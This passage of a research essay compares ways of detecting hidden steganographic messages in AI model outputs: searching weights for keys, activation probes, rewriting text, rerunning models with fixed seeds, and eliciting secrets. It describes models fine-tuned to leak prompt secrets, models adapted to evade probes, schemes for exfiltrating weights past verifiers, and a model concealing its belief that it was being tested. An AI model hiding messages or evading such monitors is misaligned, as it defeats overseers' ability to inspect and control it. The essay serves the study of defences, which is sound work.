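Christiano's argument does not cover weights that a person wrote by hand. A designer who obfuscates a program starts with the key and applies a known procedure, so making the obfuscated circuit requires no search. The designer has no need to recover the key, but the monitor gets only the obfuscated circuit.

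A short explanation of such a circuit exists. It consists of the key and the random bits that the obfuscator used, and anyone who had them could check them by running the obfuscator again. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) sets out ARC's conjecture that something similar holds for every very surprising circuit. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which scramble 3n bits in a way that can be undone, and the surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros. A random scrambling would have this property with probability of about e to the power −2ⁿ, which for n = 10 is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a reasonably short explanation that an efficient program can check, while 99% of random circuits have none. Even if this is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists, which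 is already known for constructed weights and doesn't enable a monitor to find the key.

The monitor can use the training record to detect weights that didn't come from training. If the developer saved copies of the model during training, the monitor can look for changes between two copies that are too large for gradient descent to have made in that time. It can also repeat a suspicious stretch of training on the same data and check whether it ends up with nearly the same weights.

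Using the training record works only if the record is accurate and starts early enough. In the attacks described by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Bogdanov and colleagues, a dishonest trainer tampers with the random numbers at the start and then trains normally. A record of everything after that point would look normal, so the monitor also needs to know where the random numbers came from.

A designer could also keep the key in an outside program that writes the training texts. The training record would then contain the texts without the key. However, Kaneko's result suggests that the model could learn the rule from these texts only if a monitor with the same texts could learn it too.

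### What a model can lose during training

Even if a model was trained honestly, its final weights may lack the information needed to decode its messages. Suppose two models develop a form of public-key steganography while training together, and the developer later deletes the receiver, which held the secret key. The remaining sender contains only the public key, so a monitor with only the final weights would have to break the encryption, which would be infeasible. With an earlier copy of the receiver, the monitor could decode the messages at once. Nobody has shown that training can produce public-key steganography.

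Michael Winer of ARC makes the same distinction in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Winer writes that if someone obfuscated a model's weights with iO, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and note each new structure as it forms. Winer thinks cryptography suggests that nobody could recover all of a model's knowledge from its final weights, but that recovering it from the training process is probably possible.

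Recording the training process is feasible. For a 14-gigabyte model, saving a copy at each of 500,000 training steps would take seven petabytes, but saving one every 1,000 steps would take only seven terabytes. The monitor could recreate the steps in between from the saved copies, the data, their order, the random numbers and the internal state of the training program.

A complete training record doesn't by itself explain the model, though. Winer uses the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without any training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, so a complete record could be very short, but working out AlphaZero's strategy from it would take a great deal of further work. Similarly, a monitor with a full record of the company's training run would still have to find the key in a long series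 of weights, and the key may not be in readable form in any of them.

Many developers also have no record of the start of training. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, points out that if a laboratory only does further training on a base model from 2024, ARC can't watch the base model form. He believes ARC would accept that this could be "fatal" to its plans, and that it might have to ask the laboratory to train a new model from scratch. A monitor that is looking for one key may need less of the record. If the key arose during the later training, the base model doesn't contain it, and comparing the two models could narrow the search. If the base model already had the key, the laboratory's own records wouldn't show where it came from.

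### How likely the argument is to hold

Christiano himself doesn't treat the argument as settled. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he says that all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations. But he gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

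Matolcsi puts the chance of the ambitious plan working at about zero. One of his main objections is that an explanation-finding program could use up its computing budget before it got to anything dangerous, by looking for deeper reasons behind facts the model simply picked up from its data, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". Christiano replied in the comments in 2026 that ARC now hopes to find a single explanation, with about as many parameters as the model, that covers everything the model computes and takes only facts about the data as given. A steganographic rule is part of what the model computes, so this explanation would have to include it.

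There is little evidence on either side so far. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it, and nobody has trained a network that demonstrably hides a key from someone who watched the training. A monitor could find a key even if ARC's plan fails, because it needs to explain only one mechanism in the model.

### Keys that models choose for themselves

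Copies of a model might not need a stored key if they could each come up with the same one. Researchers tested this in 2025 by asking several language models to encode short messages for another model to decode. The models couldn't run code or agree on a method in advance.

At first, the researchers supplied the key, a list of numbers. OpenAI's o3-mini was especially good at encoding, but models from DeepSeek and Google decoded its messages as well as o3-mini did. Having the same weights as the encoder gave no advantage when every decoder had the key.

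The researchers then asked each model to choose the Latin name of a bird species as its key and to encrypt with the character codes of that name. The decoder had to guess the name. GPT-4.1 decoded about half of the messages it had encoded correctly, and the other models did less well. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on phrases that mentioned one particular bird. It then chose that bird more often, and no other model could decode its messages.

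A monitor that can run the same model can guess such a key just as the receiver does. It gives the model the receiver's prompt and asks for a bird. If two copies choose independently and pick key k with probability pₖ, they agree with probability

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + … ≤ the largest pₖ

So if two copies choose the same key half the time, one key must come up at least half the time. A monitor that samples ten keys would miss it at most about once in a thousand attempts. Even if the keys matched only 1% of the time, 500 samples would almost certainly include the most common key. A random 128-bit key would defeat this kind of guessing, but two copies would practically never choose the same one.

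To do this, the monitor needs only to run the model with the right prompt, not to look inside the network. That prompt must include anything in the receiver's prompt that influences the choice of bird, such as a project name. If the two prompts are identical, the model can't give the monitor a false answer and the receiver the true one.

The result for the fine-tuned model is weaker than it sounds. The other models failed because they guessed the wrong bird, but there are only about 11,000 bird species, so a program could try every Latin name and keep any that turns the message into readable English. The training record would make this easier, since the fine-tuning phrases mention the bird.

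The researchers also asked o3-mini to hide an encrypted message in innocent-looking text that another model checked for anything suspicious. o3-mini often made arithmetic mistakes or ignored the key, so a decoder without the key did just as well as one with it. Those failures are weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable and can often run code. Better arithmetic would let a model use a stronger cipher, but it wouldn't stop a monitor from sampling the key.

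## Reading hidden payloads from a model's activations

A monitor that can't find or guess a key may still be able to read the payload inside the network, because the model must have a message before it can encode it. Researchers have tested this on language models they fine-tuned to leak secrets from their prompts. They used probes, which are small models trained to read one piece of information from the activations.

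### A model that leaks its prompt

*TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who fine-tunes a language model and publishes it as a tool for summarising documents or answering email. A company downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, believing that no confidential data can leave. But the model hides part of each prompt in its replies, and the attacker collects the replies that the company publishes or sends.

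Every token in a model's vocabulary has a number. In Meier and colleagues' scheme, tokens with odd numbers encode 1 and tokens with even numbers encode 0. The standard computer code for the letter "o" is 01101111, so the model hides it in eight tokens whose numbers are even, odd, odd, even and then odd four times. The word "A" can come first because its number, 32, is even, and "harbor" can come second because its number, 57511, is odd.

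A four-letter secret takes up 32 tokens. The experiment's prompts label these letters "Key", but they are the payload. The scheme has no steganographic key, so anyone who knows the odd–even rule can decode the text.

The researchers fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models on about 405,000 replies that followed the rule. The Llama model got all 32 bits right in 87% of its replies to familiar prompts with new secrets, and in 56% of its replies to unfamiliar prompts. The other model, Ministral, got them all right in 78% of its replies to familiar prompts, and a majority vote over three replies raised this to 97%.

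The replies were fluent, but people could usually tell them from ordinary ones. When three people compared an ordinary reply with one that carried a payload, their majority vote identified the payload reply in 91% of the Llama pairs and 86% of the Ministral pairs. They noticed odd spellings and capital letters, which appear when the natural token has the wrong parity. After further training on only about 1,500 harmless examples, the models got 65% of the bits right instead of 96%, and no payload arrived complete. After 7,000 examples, they did no better than chance. A company could therefore destroy this channel without knowing it existed.

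### Replacing the public rule with a secret one

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* shows that simple classifiers can learn the odd–even rule perfectly from examples, and proposes a rule that is harder to guess. Inside the network, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it (4,096 numbers in the Llama model). A random seed determines a direction v in the space of embeddings, and the scheme measures how far each token lies in that direction:

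bit(token) = 1 if embedding · v is above the median, otherwise 0

This rule splits the vocabulary into two halves of about 64,000 tokens each. A defender without the seeds doesn't know which tokens mean 1. In one version, eight more seeds determine which eight bits stand for each letter, so the defender also doesn't know how to turn the bits back into letters. Models also learned this rule more easily than the odd–even one. With a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, the share of secrets transmitted without error rose from 17% to 30% for Llama and from 24% to 43% for Ministral.

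The seed works as a key, but a monitor that searched the weights for it would probably not find it, because the model never receives the seed. The model is trained only on replies that follow the rule, and it learns from them which tokens to prefer. A monitor could still decode messages by working out the direction v or simply listing tokens and their bits.

Making such a list may not be very hard, because the scheme lacks the protection of a pseudorandom function. A token always encodes the same bit, whereas Hopper and colleagues' sender uses a counter, so the same phrase can encode 0 in one place and 1 in another. If the monitor puts known secrets into the prompts and correctly guesses that the model uses the standard letter codes, it knows which bit each token of a reply should carry. A thousand replies would give it 32,000 labelled tokens, enough to work out the bits of common tokens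 by counting.

The classifiers in the paper were less successful, but their results are weak evidence of how hard the rule is to recover. Some got only the token numbers, which no longer follow a pattern, and the others got a 50-number summary of each embedding instead of the full embedding. The researchers also used 42 as the seed for splitting the vocabulary. A monitor that knew the method and had the same software could find that seed by trying each integer from zero.

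### Why a changed distribution proves little

Steganography detection usually compares suspect text with ordinary text. A fine-tuned model has no clear baseline for this comparison, because honest fine-tuning also changes a model's choice of words. A test that flags every departure from the original model would flag every fine-tuned model. According to *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, most of the leaking models differed from their originals no more than would be expected from heavy fine-tuning.

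The paper also calculates the smallest change that would make a model prefer the token its payload requires. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 50%, the required token has 30%, and all the others share the remaining 20%. The cheapest solution makes the first two equally likely. It replaces both probabilities with their geometric mean, √(0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.387, and then rescales everything so that the total is 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is then

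ln(1 / (2 × 0.387 + 0.2)) ≈ 0.026

This tiny figure is realistic for a scheme that splits the vocabulary into two groups, because the second most likely token will often be in the group the payload needs.

The paper also applies the figure to a scheme with 1,024 groups, which would hide ten bits in every token, but the example doesn't fit that scheme. The payload could require any of the 1,024 groups, and only one of them contains the token with a probability of 30%. If 1,022 other groups share the remaining 20% equally, the required token usually has a probability of about 0.02%, and the same formula gives a divergence of about 1.2, nearly 50 times as large. The argument that fine-tuning can mask the change is therefore much stronger for one bit per token, as in the experiments, than for ten.

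### Probes trained on planted secrets

To read payloads from a suspect model's activations, the monitor first needs examples whose payloads it knows. The researchers made up 1,000 four-letter secrets and added each one to a harmless request, such as a request for a short story. They recorded the activations at four layers while the model wrote 32 tokens, trained probes on 800 of the examples and tested them on the other 200. They repeated this with the base model, the version before fine-tuning.

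The base model was also given the secret, so its activations may contain some trace of it even though the model isn't leaking anything. Recovering the secret from the suspect model's activations therefore doesn't prove a leak by itself. The test is whether the suspect model's activations contain more information about the secret than the base model's do while writing an unrelated story.

The researchers tried two kinds of probe, which differ mainly in what the monitor has to know:

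| | Bit probes | Secret probes |
|---|---|---|
| What they predict | Each of the 32 payload bits | The embeddings of the secret's four letters |
| Activations they use | Those at the token that carries the bit | Those at all 32 tokens |
| What the monitor must know | How the scheme turns letters into bits, and where each bit goes | Which part of the prompt the model might be leaking |
| Labels for training | The bits that each planted secret produces | The planted secrets |
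| Score for guessing | 50% of bits | Cosine similarity of 0 |

A bit probe is a logistic regression, which adds up the activations with learned weights and predicts 1 if the total is high enough. Each bit has its own probe at each layer. In the early and middle layers, the probes performed much the same on the fine-tuned models as on the base models. At the final layer, they got 95–100% of the bits right in most of the fine-tuned models but only about 60% in the base models. Results were weakest for the version with secret letter codes and for the Ministral model that had all its weights fine-tuned. The paper reports an overall gain over the base models of up to 33%.

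This result is less surprising than it looks, because the network's final layer determines its next token. A probe there may largely be detecting which token the model is about to write, and in a leaking model that token depends on the payload bit. A monitor able to label the bits could learn much the same thing by comparing the labels with the finished text.

The secret probes are more useful for a monitor that doesn't know the scheme. They combine the activations from all 32 tokens and predict the letters' embeddings without any information about bits. Their score is the cosine similarity between the predicted and true embeddings, which is 1 for a perfect prediction. The score was 0.51 for a Llama model with secret letter codes, one of the harder cases, compared with 0.18 for the base model.

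The probes also worked on models trained partly on ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning on leaks alone had lowered the models' average scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by 9 to 33 percentage points, which a careful buyer would notice. Most models lost far less when ordinary instructions made up a quarter of their training. The bit probes got at least 96% of the bits right in 15 of the 16 models trained this way, and the secret probes beat the base model every time.

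### When the text carries a masked payload

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* includes an experiment that comes closer to encryption. The researchers trained models to XOR the 32 bits with a mask computed from the secret itself before hiding them. They say the result is impossible to decode from the text, because computing the mask requires already knowing the secret.

There are only 456,976 possible four-letter secrets, so someone with the seeds could use a computer to mask each one and look for the match. The mask still stops a monitor without the seeds from reading the bits as ordinary letter codes.

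The secret probes still scored higher on the fine-tuned models than on the base models, except for the Ministral model whose weights had all changed. The bit probes did worse, giving a clear signal in only three of eight cases, all with the standard letter codes. So a transformation that makes the text harder to decode doesn't necessarily remove the secret from the activations. However, the mask was simple and wasn't designed to make the activations unreadable.

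A more basic weakness of these experiments is that the probes, like the statistical tests, compare a suspect model with its base model. Benign fine-tuning, such as training a model never to repeat passwords, might also make the model's activations carry more information about a line of the prompt marked "secret", without making the model leak it. Researchers would have to test many benignly fine-tuned models to find out how often the probes raise false alarms.

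### Choosing prompts that expose the payload

In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each secret could now be any four printable characters, which gives about 81 million possibilities. The researchers used the linear secret probe and a small neural network trained for the same task.

A probe flagged a model only if the model's score at every layer checked was above a threshold that 5% of the base model's scores would exceed. Each probe flagged four of the five leaking models. The linear probe missed a Qwen model and the neural network missed a Llama model, so together they caught all five.

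A model can be adapted to defeat probes like these and still leak. The researchers adapted five models in this way, and neither probe flagged any of them on varied prompts. Westphal and colleagues then used information theory to work out where the payload must be in such a model and how a monitor could make it detectable again.

The activations can be divided into a part that reflects what the prompt is about and a part that reflects incidental wording, such as whether a user writes "Could you fix my essay?" or "My essay needs fixing, please help". If the first part looks the same as in an honest model, it can't reveal the secret by itself. The second part can't reveal it by itself either, because the secret doesn't depend on the wording. But the model still gets the secret into its reply, so the two parts together must contain it.

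Masking in white-box programs similarly splits a hidden value into shares, none of which reveals it alone. Incidental wording can act as one share, and a probe trained on a limited number of varied prompts may never learn to combine it with the others.

The remedy is to give the model less incidental wording to work with. The researchers prove that

information about the secret in the first part ≥ H − δ − η

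where H is the amount of information in the secret, δ is the amount that the receiver fails to recover, and η is the remaining variation in the second part once the content and the first part are fixed. A random secret of four printable characters contains about 26.3 bits. If the receiver misses one bit's worth and the wording contributes ten, the first part must contain at least 15.3 bits about the secret. An honest model's first part would contain almost none.

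To reduce η in practice, the researchers wrote prompts from a single template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", changing only the words in brackets. They started with 250 of these in a set of 2,000 prompts, then replaced more of the varied prompts, 250 at a time. As the share of template prompts rose, the probes extracted more information about the secret. By the end, both kinds of probe separated all five adapted models from their base models.

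The models still transmitted 52% to 77% of secrets exactly on template prompts, compared with 58% to 79% on varied ones, so they hadn't simply stopped adapting their behaviour to the secret. The researchers repeated the test with two other templates to measure the uncertainty.

A monitor can also restrict the prompts too much. When the researchers changed only the secret and kept the rest of the prompt the same, they could learn a great deal about the secret even from the base models' activations. The secret is the only difference between such examples, so a high score means little without a comparison.

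The inequality concerns information, not the computation needed to extract it, so an efficient probe might still fail. The probes' success is an experimental result about these five models. The theory also assumes that the two parts can be cleanly separated, which the researchers could only approximate by controlling the prompts.

They had adapted the models using varied prompts, so the template test had the advantage that the models had not been trained against it. Westphal and colleagues describe their work as a study of one kind of attack and warn against treating probes as a complete defence.

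### Payloads without keys

None of these probes recovers a seed or any other key. A successful secret probe shows that a model is probably leaking, which may be enough for a company to stop using it. But the probe doesn't read the secret reliably, since a cosine similarity of 0.51 is far from a perfect prediction.

Bit probes come closer to a decoder. If they predict each bit with 99% accuracy and their errors are independent, they get all 32 bits right about 72% of the time. At 95% accuracy, this falls to 19%. A monitor that has kept its logs could recreate the activations behind an old reply and apply the probes to them. In these experiments, though, the logs would also contain the prompt with the secret in plain text, so the probes would mainly help establish that a particular reply had carried the secret.

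The company whose model hides unrelated sentences in its weekly summaries has a harder problem than the researchers, who could train their probes because they chose the secrets and knew where the models would look for them. If a model makes up its own payload, the monitor has no labels to train a probe on. The monitor could plant likely secrets in the engineering notes, such as the name of a takeover target, and test whether the activations carry them into the summary. But this would miss any payload that the monitor hadn't thought of.

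Methods that don't need labels may help. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so researchers don't have to specify what to look for. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

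A belief like that is easy to put into words. A payload of 32 arbitrary bits may be harder, because it might account for so little of an activation that a description could omit it and still allow a good reconstruction. But a model about to hide a sentence might represent the sentence, or its intention to hide something, in a form the method can describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that AI agents with this tool did better than other methods at investigating a model trained to misbehave, and could succeed without the model's training data.

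The tested schemes are much weaker than the ones for which cryptographers have proofs. A fixed split of the vocabulary is not a pseudorandom function, and none of the researchers obfuscated the computation that turned a secret into a choice of words. The results are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a payload where a simple probe can read it, but they don't show whether a probe would work on a network that performs the whole computation on encrypted values, as the main constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) do.

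### Activation monitors in use

Developers already use tools that read activations, though for broader purposes than finding steganography. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it now focuses on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult.

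One reason for the change is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that it is becoming more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The company with the suspicious summaries should therefore take an alarm from an activation monitor seriously, but the absence of an alarm wouldn't rule out a hidden payload.

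## Monitoring the text alone compared with using the weights

Activation monitors need access to the running model. If the company sends its weekly summaries to an outside auditor, the auditor may have only the text.

### What a monitor can learn from text

The text alone is enough to catch careless schemes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that need little compute. One looks for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of digits. The other uses a language model to measure how surprising each text is, and flags the most surprising ones. A sender can get past the first filter by turning digits into words, and past the second by choosing only among likely wordings. Meier and colleagues' models used a cruder scheme, and most readers noticed the odd spellings it produced.

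No filter of this kind works against a provably secure scheme. Rinberg and colleagues restate a theorem by Hopper and colleagues about efficient tests. If a test flags a fraction α of ordinary texts, there is a steganographic scheme whose texts it flags with probability at most

α + δ

where δ is the best efficient attacker's advantage against the pseudorandom function. A test that flags 1% of ordinary texts would raise about one false alarm every two years on the company's summaries. If every summary carried a payload, it would still raise about one alarm every two years. A more perceptive reader or a more capable AI model would do no better unless it could break the pseudorandom function. (The scheme in the theorem packs in almost as many bits as the text can hold, and may take impractically long to run. Pang and Bai's scheme hides less but is practical.)

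The monitor can still limit how much a sender hides, because a payload can't contain more information than the choice of wording does. If a summary has 50 places where two wordings are equally likely and is otherwise fixed, it can carry at most 50 hidden bits.

### Rewriting the text

A monitor that can't detect a payload may be able to destroy it. Suppose the company has a separate program rephrase every summary before anyone reads it. In Hopper and colleagues' secret-key scheme, the function value of a changed block has nothing to do with the payload, so the receiver gets the right bit only half the time. If the program changes 90% of the blocks, the receiver's accuracy falls from 75% to

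0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 50% = 52.5%

By Shannon's theorem, the sender then needs about 550 blocks per payload bit, instead of just over five. The program needs neither the key nor the sender's weights, but it shouldn't be another copy of the suspect model, which would also have the key and could hide the payload again.

*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) reports that rewriting defeats all of its embedding methods, because it destroys the signals in both characters and tokens. It adds that small models can lose exact details, such as passwords or configuration values, when they rewrite. A company might therefore prefer to rewrite only suspicious texts. *StegoGuard-LM* (2026) tested this approach on payloads hidden in the choice of synonyms. Rewriting every text disrupted most of the payloads, but a cautious detector rarely triggered a rewrite,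 and a more active version of the defence rewrote 16 of 48 harmless replies. Against a provably secure scheme, the detector would trigger no more often on texts with payloads than on harmless ones, so the company would have to rewrite everything.

A sender can also hide the payload in the meaning instead of the wording. A summary that covers five projects can list them in 120 different orders, so the order can encode almost seven bits. Over 52 weekly summaries, that is about 359 bits, enough for a sentence of 44 characters, and a faithful rewrite would keep the order. The company could prevent this by always listing projects alphabetically, but the model could also encode data in its choice of which facts to mention. Such channels have low capacity, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) names as the main drawback of methods that hide information in whole sentences.

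In *Despite Instructions* (2026), AI agents developed their own codes while playing repeated games. When another agent rewrote the final messages of ten games, the receivers correctly decoded 45% of them, down from 98.8%. They did about as poorly on the 28 of 160 rewrites that the researchers judged to have kept the facts of an accurate message. They decoded only 12 of those, compared with all 28 originals.

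The agents did much better when they could adapt to the rewriting. In three further games, the researchers rewrote every message from the start. The agents learned more slowly but reached 75% to 87.5% accuracy by round 60, compared with 100% in matching games without rewriting. The paper also cites Mathew and colleagues (2025), who found that steganographic strategies can survive paraphrasing if they are optimised against it. Rewriting is therefore most useful when the sender and receiver can no longer adapt their code to the rewritten messages.

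### Rerunning the model

Rinberg and colleagues propose a defence that uses the weights without searching them for a key. They consider an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model and wants to smuggle the weights out in the model's replies.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a sampling program picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can repeat the process and should get the same text. In the proposed system, a separate verification server repeats the process for a random sample of replies and checks each token.

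The match isn't always exact. Computers round numbers, and a busy server may add them in a different order each time, which slightly changes the probabilities. This can change the chosen token if the random number is very close to the boundary between two options, though in the experiments it left only about 2% of tokens undetermined. The verifier therefore estimates how likely each token is given these variations, and flags the unlikely ones. To avoid detection, the attacker has to choose among the tokens that the verifier would accept, so a position with n acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ n bits.

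For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, this reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. If a server sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper reports the false alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the list of contributions.

Short secrets are harder to protect. Suppose 2% of tokens have two acceptable options and the rest have one. An 800-token reply then gives the attacker about 16 choices, enough to hide 16 bits. That is far less than the roughly 630 bits Pang and Bai's method hides in a reply of that length, but eight replies could still leak a 128-bit key. Rinberg and colleagues caution that an attacker might also find prompts that leave more tokens undetermined.

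Checking a finished reply takes less compute than generating it, because the verifier can process the whole text in one pass instead of token by token. The verifier can also check a random sample instead of every reply. If 1% of replies carry payloads, a sample of 460 will include at least one with 99% probability.

The system depends on five trust assumptions:

- The verification server runs its code correctly.
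- The logs contain every message that leaves the server, and nobody can alter them.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which messages the verifier checks.
- The verification server doesn't leak the weights itself.
- The attacker can't choose or influence the random numbers.

The last assumption matters because an attacker who tries 5,000 seeds will almost certainly find one whose text happens to carry ten chosen bits. That text would pass every check, because the model does produce it from that seed.

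### Why rerunning passes a model that hides messages itself

Suppose an honest model gives "the team fixed" a probability of 60% and "engineers repaired" 40%. The sampling program picks the first wording if its random number is below 0.6 and the second otherwise. The number is 0.7, but a sender wants to use "the team fixed" to hide a 0.

| | Probability of "the team fixed" | Wording sent | Wording when rerun |
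|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model and server | 60% | "engineers repaired" | "engineers repaired" |
| Honest model, tampered server | 60% | "the team fixed" | "engineers repaired" |
| Model that hides the 0 itself | 84% | "the team fixed" | "the team fixed" |

The tampered server ignores the random number, so the rerun exposes it. The model in the last row applies Hopper and colleagues' two-draw rule inside the network, which raises the probability of the wording it needs from 60% to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. The verifier has the same weights, so it calculates the same 84% and gets the same text. Rinberg and colleagues say that their scheme doesn't protect against a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour.

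Rerunning the model with the same seed does detect most published steganographic schemes, because in those schemes a program outside the model picks the tokens. The verifier doesn't need the key, even though no efficient test of the text alone could detect the payload. The security proofs assume that the observer knows only the probabilities of ordinary texts, but the verifier also knows which text the seed should have produced.

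A successful rerun would let the company rule out most tampering outside the model and confirm that the summaries came from the weights the monitor is studying. A mismatch with an earlier version of the model would prove little, because legitimate training also changes the probabilities.

### Getting models to reveal secrets

Researchers have also compared access levels directly, by training models to keep a secret and then trying to get it out of them. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model:

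- **Secret word:** the model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- **Encoded instruction:** the prompt contains an instruction such as "reply in the Polish language", written in Base64, a standard way to represent data as letters and digits. The model follows the instruction but won't reveal it.
- **User's gender:** the model answers as if it knows whether the user is male or female. For example, it recommends 18 milligrams of iron a day to a woman and 8 to a man. If asked directly, it denies knowing.

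A second, smaller model acted as the auditor. It was given the type of secret to look for and allowed one guess, or five if the secret was the encoded instruction.

The most successful black-box method was prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. A variant had the model write the user's next message instead, because training had taught it to keep the secret only when it spoke as the assistant. Showing the model many examples of assistants that revealed secrets didn't work.

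The white-box methods included the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they make most likely, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can often interpret. Adding random noise to the activations was largely ineffective.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues later tested a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). The table shows the results when the suspect model was asked directly for its secret. For the encoded instruction, the scores measure how close the best guess was to the real instruction.

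| Secret | Best black-box method | Best earlier white-box method | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Largely ineffective in English | 4% | 21% |
| Encoded instruction | Over 90% | 52% | 59% |
| User's gender (guessing gives 50%) | Over 90% | About 90% | 91% in a simpler version |

Prefilling was much better at eliciting the secret word when the researchers asked for it in another language. Cywiński and colleagues think the training suppressed the English word but not its translations.

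White-box methods did poorly on the secret word partly because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its activations. They were more useful when the model was using the word. For example, when a model described its word as "both a metal and a color", the logit lens showed "gold" and its translations in several languages. Similarly, the company's monitor should study the activations while the model is writing summaries rather than while it is denying that it hides anything.

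Larger comparisons also favour black-box methods. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent investigated 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country. The agent identified 35.5% of the behaviours by chatting with the models, and 58.0% with the best black-box tool, which generates many varied texts for the model to continue. White-box tools helped with some models, but none did as well as the best black-box tools. The hardest models to investigate had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the most effective training against confessing. No tool of either kind raised the agent's success on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points.

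The weights are more useful when a model's own account is missing or false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. If a model explained its rule truthfully, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method. If it gave no explanation or a false one, methods that measure how strongly each part of the input affects the decision improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. The other white-box methods, including the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results on implanted behaviours can depend heavily on how the model was trained, and may not apply to behaviours that arise naturally.

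### Why a cryptographic key is harder to elicit

These secrets are much easier to find than a cryptographic key. The gender question has only two possible answers, and there are only some thousands of common English words, so a monitor could try them all, which it can't do with 128-bit keys. The logit lens can also display these secrets because words in the model's vocabulary name them, but no word in the vocabulary stands for a random key. Base64 has no key, and the original model could already decode some of it.

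More importantly, prefilling works only if the model can state its key. A model might be able to compute with a key without being able to recite it, just as people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they balance. Its completion of "My key is:" would then be a guess.

The payload is more like the secrets in these experiments. If the company's second copy of the model decodes a sentence from each summary, the monitor could give the model a summary and start its answer with "The hidden message is:". The logit lens or an activation oracle might also reveal words from the sentence. A plausible answer wouldn't be proof, since models make things up and Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle often guesses wrong. But the monitor could give the model many summaries with known payloads and check whether the answers match.

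### The monitors compared

The table lists the main kinds of monitor, including those that try to extract a key or decode messages. Several can work together. For example, rerunning the model can rule out a tampered server before the monitor spends months searching the weights.

| Monitor | What it needs | What it can detect or stop | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the text | The text | Schemes that change the distribution of the text | A secure pseudorandom function whose key the monitor lacks |
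| Rewriting | Control of the text before the receiver gets it, and a trusted rewriter | Payloads in the exact wording, which it removes without detecting them | A payload in the meaning, or agents that adapt to the rewriting |
| Rerunning the model | The weights, prompts, seeds and trustworthy logs | A program outside the model that changes its choice of tokens | Weights that do the hiding themselves, or seeds chosen by the attacker |
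| Questioning and prefilling | Chosen inputs, and control over the start of the answer | Secrets that the model can put into words | A key that the model uses but can't state |
| Running the model as a decoder | A model with the shared key, the text and sometimes the prompt | Secret-key schemes, even if the key is disguised | Public-key encryption with the decoding key stored elsewhere |
| Key extraction | The weights, and usually knowledge of the cipher | Keys with little or no disguise, such as those in a hand-built AES network | Secure obfuscation, or an unknown function |
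| Probes on activations | Activations, planted secrets and an honest model for comparison | Payloads that ordinary fine-tuning has taught a model to hide | A computation on encrypted values, or a model adapted to evade probes |
| Study of the training record | Saved copies of the model, the data and the random numbers | Keys added during training, and weights that training couldn't have produced | A false or incomplete record, or a key that is never in readable form |
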